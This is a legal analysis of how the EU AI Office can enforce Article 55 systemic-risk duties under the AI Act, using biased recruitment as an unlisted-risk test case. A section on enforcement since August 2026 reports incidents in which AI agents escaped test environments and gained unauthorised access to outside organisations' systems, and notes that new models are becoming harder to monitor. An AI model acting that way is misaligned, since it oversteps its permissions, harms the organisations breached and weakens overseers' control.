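Evidence that a provider followed the Code changes the likely result of a dispute, but not the provider's duty. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and both wrongly decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk. One signed the Code and has records of the research it consulted, the candidates it considered and its reasons for rejecting each. The other did not sign and has only a short memo. Both have failed to assess a systemic risk, but the Commission will find it harder to show that the signatory was negligent, and may decide not to try.

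A signatory's duty is narrower in practice because the company is less likely to face consequences for its mistake. But the same records can also count against it. If its Model Report describes no search beyond the four risks, the company has given the Commission written proof that it did not follow the Code.

#### Setting priorities

The Code probably has its largest practical effect by influencing the AI Office's priorities. Suppose the Office has the staff to examine 20 risk assessments closely each year, and five signatories each submit assessments of the four specified risks. If the Office starts with those 20, it will have no capacity left to examine other risks. A company that noticed this could skip the search for other risks for several years without anyone objecting.

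The duty would still exist throughout that time. The Office could change its priorities after a complaint, a serious incident or a warning from the scientific panel, without new legislation. Its priorities also do not bind other institutions. If a model provider had promised in a contract with a recruitment software firm to comply with the AI Act, and the firm sued over biased output, a national court would have to decide what Article 55 required. It could not dismiss the claim just because the AI Office had focused on cyberattacks.

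## Whether the AI Office can demand assessment of an unlisted risk

Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, including Article 55. None of the enforcement provisions mentions the Code's four risks, so the Commission can investigate how a company handled the risk of discrimination, just as it can for cyber offence. Ordering the company to assess a risk is harder, because no provision of the Act gives the Commission exactly that power.

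### Finding out whether a company looked

Enforcement starts with monitoring, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act. Adherence to approved codes is only one part of what it can monitor. Under Recital 162, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Office should investigate on its own initiative as well as at the request of the national authorities that supervise AI products, so it doesn't need a complaint to begin.

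Complaints can still help, but few people can make them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about Articles 53 to 55 only from firms that build AI systems on someone else's model. The firm must identify itself and explain why it qualifies, which could be awkward if it depends on the model's provider. The Commission's separate complaint tool for the general public excludes those articles. A job applicant who suspects that a model is biased therefore can't use either channel to allege a breach of Article 55. An employee of the provider can report a breach anonymously through the whistleblower tool, and may be outsiders' only source on whether the company searched seriously for risks.

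The scientific panel can also prompt an investigation. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the panel to send a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The article's heading refers to systemic risks, but this condition does not, so the panel could arguably raise biased recruitment without first showing that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It would still need evidence about a particular model, such as a study showing that the model ranked equally qualified applicants differently.

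The Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and must decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It may close the alert without using them.

The simplest power, the request for information, is probably the most useful one for an unlisted risk. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess compliance. The AI Office could ask a signatory which risks it considered in its open search, which ones it rejected, and why. It could ask a company that hasn't signed the Code the same questions. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send such a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

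It is less clear that Article 91 lets the Office demand new tests. If a company has never compared how the model treats 10,000 pairs of CVs, the results don't exist, and an order to produce them looks more like an order to do research than a request for information. But the Office may not need the results, because a company's truthful reply that it has no assessment of discrimination is evidence that it didn't make one.

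A company might object that such questions force it to incriminate itself. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents but could not compel answers that amounted to admitting an infringement. The same principle would probably apply here, so the AI Office should be able to request a company's list of candidate risks but not require it to explain why it breached Article 55.

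### Testing the model

The Office can also evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this either to check a provider's compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks at Union level". The Office can investigate these risks without an alert from the scientific panel, because the article mentions alerts only as something that applies "in particular". Christoph, by contrast, described the investigation as following an alert.

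A provider would have a weak objection if it argued that biased recruitment is not a systemic risk and that the Office therefore has no power to investigate it. The Office finds out whether a risk is systemic by investigating it, so this argument would require the Office to have the results before it could start. The compliance ground also does not require the Office to prove that the risk is systemic.

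The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify the access it wants, which must suit the aims of the evaluation. This access can extend to the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which would stop the provider from learning the test questions and training the model to pass them.

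A test for biased recruitment would need little of this. The Office could send pairs of CVs through the ordinary programming interface and compare the recommendations. It would also need to test less advanced models, because the condition in doubt is whether frontier models make the risk significantly worse. For that comparison, it could use older models with published weights, which anyone can run without the developer's permission.

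If the Office lacks the expertise, the Commission can appoint independent experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. For the four specified risks, many of the best evaluators work regularly for the leading AI companies. Researchers who study discrimination may have fewer such ties.

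### The gap in Article 93

Once the Office has found a problem, one would expect the Commission to be able to order the provider to comply with Article 55. The European Commission's *Article 93*, in the version that applies since 27 July 2026, does not quite allow this. It lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- under point (a), "appropriate measures to comply with" Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and authorised representatives
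- under point (b), measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
- under point (c), restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission can't use that point to order a provider to assess either an unlisted risk such as discrimination or a listed one such as cyber offence. The gap matters more for unlisted risks because companies already assess most of the four listed ones.

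The omission may be a mistake. Recital 164 of the Act treats requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general, and lawmakers had no obvious reason to let the Commission order a provider to supply a missing copyright policy but not a missing assessment of catastrophic risk. The omission could also be deliberate. Articles 53 and 54 form one section of the Act, and lawmakers may have thought that point (b) dealt with systemic risks separately, by requiring an evaluation first to protect providers from unfounded demands.

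In either case, a court would be unlikely to read Article 55 into point (a). The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and penalties in EU law need a clear legal basis.

The Commission has several ways around the gap, each with a limit. It can carry out the assessment itself under Article 92 and then demand mitigation under point (b). This would reduce the bias if the Office found enough evidence, but it moves the work from the company that knows the model best to a small public office. The Commission could also use point (a) indirectly, because Article 53 and its annex require providers of the most advanced models to document how they evaluated them. An order to complete that documentation would show that an assessment was missing, but it would not require the provider to make one.

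Point (c) does not expressly require a prior evaluation, so in theory the Commission could keep a model off the market until its provider had assessed discrimination. But every measure under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawing a model that millions of people use for other purposes because it might rank job applicants unfairly would rarely meet that standard. A restriction limited to recruitment software would be easier to defend, if the provider could apply one.

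An agreement may be the most practical solution. During a "structured dialogue", a provider can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a provider might offer to test each new model for biased recruitment and correct any gap above one percentage point. The provider would get certainty without a fine, and the Commission would get the continuing assessment it could not order. If the provider broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

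The procedural regulation adds interim measures to these powers. The Commission may impose them on a *prima facie* finding of an infringement (one that appears justified at first sight) if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures include stopping a provider from making a model available. However, the regulation is an implementing act, based on provisions that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A provider could argue that interim measures are a new power rather than a detailed arrangement, so the Commission has supplemented the Act unlawfully. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models and that the regulation only settles when it may do so before a full investigation. The provider's argument seems strong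 enough to make the Commission cautious, especially over a slow-moving harm such as discrimination, where urgency would also be hard to prove.

### Fines and the effect of signing

The gap in Article 93 does not affect fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation", which include Article 55. It doesn't have to request a measure first. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that turnover was below €500 million.

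The same maximum fine applies to companies that withhold information, give misleading answers, refuse access to a model or ignore a requested measure. If a company skipped its search for risks and then told the Office it had done one, it could be fined for the false reply as well as for the missing assessment.

A fine punishes a breach but does not by itself get the risk assessed. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which charge a company for each day it fails to obey, but only in the sentence on calculating amounts. It doesn't expressly empower the Commission to impose them. Instead, the possibility of another fine if the breach continues puts pressure on the provider to assess the risk.

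When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must also take into account commitments made in a code of practice. This rule concerns only the amount, so a commitment can't turn a breach into compliance. The rule also doesn't change the 3% ceiling or require the Commission to reduce the fine. Under the guidelines, the Commission may give credit only for commitments that a company has implemented. A broken commitment could lead to a higher fine, because a company that promised to search for other risks can hardly argue that it didn't know it should.

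The Commission also can't fine a company simply for breaking the Code. The Code isn't a provision of the Act, so the Commission must show that the same conduct infringed Article 55.

The Commission normally has five years to impose the fine. If the infringement is continuing, that period starts only when the infringement ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. If a company never assessed the risk of discrimination and withdrew its model in March 2028, the Commission would have until March 2033 to fine it, or until March 2038 at the latest if it kept taking steps in the case. Court proceedings would extend the deadline further.

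### How a provider can defend itself

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The provider can see the documents in the Commission's file, although some are open only to outside lawyers and experts. Article 94 also gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product supervision. These include the right to be told the exact grounds for a measure and, normally, to have at least ten working days to respond.

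A provider that loses can go to the EU courts. The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. For other decisions, such as a demand for access to a model, the provider can bring an ordinary action for annulment, and the courts usually defer to the Commission on complex technical judgements unless it made an obvious error.

Both kinds of case could raise the question of unlisted risks. If the Commission fined a company for not assessing the risk of biased recruitment, the judges would have to decide what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means, because that is a question of law. They would probably give the Commission more freedom over how to measure the bias. A company's appeal may therefore produce the first binding interpretation of Article 3(65).

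### Three companies and one unlisted risk

Suppose three companies each have a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and offer a model that hundreds of recruitment tools use. Outside researchers find that all three models recommend applicants from one ethnic group less often than equally qualified applicants from another. None of the companies has assessed this as a systemic risk. Each could be fined up to 3% of its turnover, or €600 million, but the Commission's chances of successfully fining them differ greatly.

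| | Signatory that skipped the open search | Signatory that searched and reasonably rejected the risk | Non-signatory that assessed only the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for a fine | Articles 55(1) and 101(1)(a) | The same | The same |
| What the Commission must prove | The company failed to look for possible systemic risks, at least negligently | The risk is systemic, and a careful company would have recognised it | The company's own method left out possible systemic risks, at least negligently |
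| Best defence | Biased recruitment is not a systemic risk, so the company broke only the Code | Its records show a careful decision on an unsettled point | Biased recruitment is not a systemic risk, and the Act lets it choose its own method |
| Effect of code commitments on the amount | Little or no credit, and possibly a higher fine | Strong argument for a low fine | None |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €600 million | €600 million |

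The Office could most easily challenge the signatory that skipped the search required by Measure 2.1. It could ask for the company's list of candidate risks and its reasons for rejecting them, and the company would have neither. The company's best defence is that the omission made no difference. It would argue that Article 55 never required an assessment if biased recruitment fails the specificity condition, and that the Commission can't fine a company for breaking a voluntary code.

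The Commission has a good answer, because the duty in Article 55(1) includes identifying possible systemic risks. A company that did not look for them has breached the duty, whatever it would have found. On this view, the Commission must show only that biased recruitment was plausible enough as a systemic risk to deserve examination, which is much easier than proving that it was one. The Code's own appendices support the Commission, because they list non-discrimination among the matters to consider when identifying risks. The company's defence would be stronger if the Court decided that discrimination could never meet the legal definition of systemic risk, but the Commission could then point to other risks the company had ignored.

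By contrast, suppose the signatory that searched properly found in tests that its new model had the same small gap as an older one. To fine the company, the Commission would have to prove that it was wrong to reject the risk and at least negligent in doing so. That would be very difficult, because the law is unsettled and the company has good records of its decision. A realistic fine is zero, although the theoretical maximum is €600 million.

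The Commission could still evaluate the model itself and, if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, request mitigation. It could also send its results to the company, which would have to consider them when it next searched for risks. The Office can therefore often obtain a new assessment without establishing that the first one broke the law.

The non-signatory never promised to search for other risks, so the Commission can't accuse it of breaking a commitment. But the company must still show that it complies in an adequate alternative way, and assessing exactly the Code's four risks is a poor way to show this. If it argues that experts identified those four as the important ones, the Commission can reply that the same experts also required a search for others. The company would do better to give its own reasons, based on the Act's definition, for excluding discrimination.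 Without them, the case against it resembles the case against the signatory that never searched.

The Commission probably still has to prove an infringement, so a provider that gives a weak explanation may face more questions and an evaluation long before any penalty.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The first formal requests, sent on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company does not risk a fine for failing to answer a "simple request". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described a similar process for these requests, in which the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another and fine the company if it still does not reply. The Act itself does not require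 a second request, and The Next Web reported that refusing a request is enough for a fine.

Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, how they deal with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name discrimination or any other harm outside the Code's four listed risks. However, she described the topics of the questions, not their exact wording, so the Article 55 questions may also have covered how companies search for risks.

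Later requests followed the summer's accidents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in one incident, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations in the other. The Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. In November, Uuk relayed a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, as well as about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

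All of this concerns cyber offence and loss of control, which are on the Code's list, and lawyers disagree about the limits of the Act even there. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also accessed three companies' systems during a test, legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Settling such disputes over listed risks leaves the Office less time for a test case on an unlisted one.

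The Commission has threatened to use its strongest measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, and the same threat would be much less credible if the risk were biased hiring.

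The AI Office's staffing also makes it more likely to focus on the listed risks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 staff in the whole Office and over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Associated Press reported a team of 38 additional people at the end of July (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*), but in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40. These counts may cover different groups. By any of them, the Office has few specialists for each leading provider, and more of them know about cybersecurity than about employment discrimination.

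Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the Office to begin with widespread priority issues such as safety and security, and so far it has. Choosing to start with these issues doesn't suggest that the Office regards other risks as outside the Act.

Some evidence suggests that the AI Office does not see itself as limited to the Code's four listed risks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million and divided into six lots. Four lots matched the four risks. A fifth covered "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way models interact with people and institutions, and the sixth was for software to run evaluations. The Office therefore sought help with social risks before it had any power to demand access to a model. The call for bids does not show that the Office considers any particular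 social harm systemic, but paying for this work would make little sense if the Office could examine only the four listed risks.

Some outsiders want the Office to go further. Uuk's November newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims instead of relying on them.

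Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that another obstacle is that companies present value judgements as technical findings and need not disclose them as choices. She proposes that the Office keep a public taxonomy of the points where companies make such choices, starting with risk identification. Companies would have to record each decision against the taxonomy but could still decide as they wished. This would suit unlisted risks well, because a company's decision that discrimination, for example, is not "specific" to frontier models depends partly on data and partly on how much extra harm the company considers significant. At present, only the data may look open to challenge.

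### Grok and the ban on sexual images

The sexual images that people made with Grok are the best-known harm outside the four listed risks, and they show why the Commission may prefer other laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act to establish whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers over AI models. Under the Digital Services Act, it also did not have to decide whether the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is the hardest question under Article 55.

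In the October newsletter, Uuk summarises an analysis of ChatGPT by Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher who supports a similar division. She sees the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks to fundamental rights that come from a service's design and use. But it doesn't regulate how companies train models, so she considers the AI Act necessary too. She also recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. If they did, a finding that X had ignored the danger could prompt the AI Office to ask what xAI knew about the model.

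Since 2 December 2026, the Commission has had a more direct route through the AI Act's ban on systems that make such images by design or because they lack reasonable safeguards. The Commission says the AI Office enforces the Act's prohibitions when a system and its underlying model come from the same provider, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions. Under the ban, the Commission does not have to show that the images affect the Union market or that frontier models make the problem worse. The maximum fine is also higher for prohibited practices, at 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million.

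The procedure for such cases was still unfinished shortly before the ban took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, dated 19 November, is about draft rules for AI systems, which are separate from the rules already in force for model providers.

The ban doesn't replace Article 55. If xAI supplied its model to an independent company whose app produced the images, the ban would apply to the app, while xAI's duty to look for risks in the model would still come from Article 55. Because xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, the Office can also ask how xAI dealt with such images in its open search, even if the Office never decides whether they meet the definition of systemic risk. But the Office now has little reason to build an Article 55 case on these images, because a breach of the ban would be easier to prove.

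Biased recruitment is a more likely test of Article 55. The Act does not ban ordinary bias in ranking applicants, and its rules for high-risk recruitment tools do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the duty to assess systemic risks is the main way under the Act to make a model's provider examine the problem, though victims can use discrimination and data protection law against employers.
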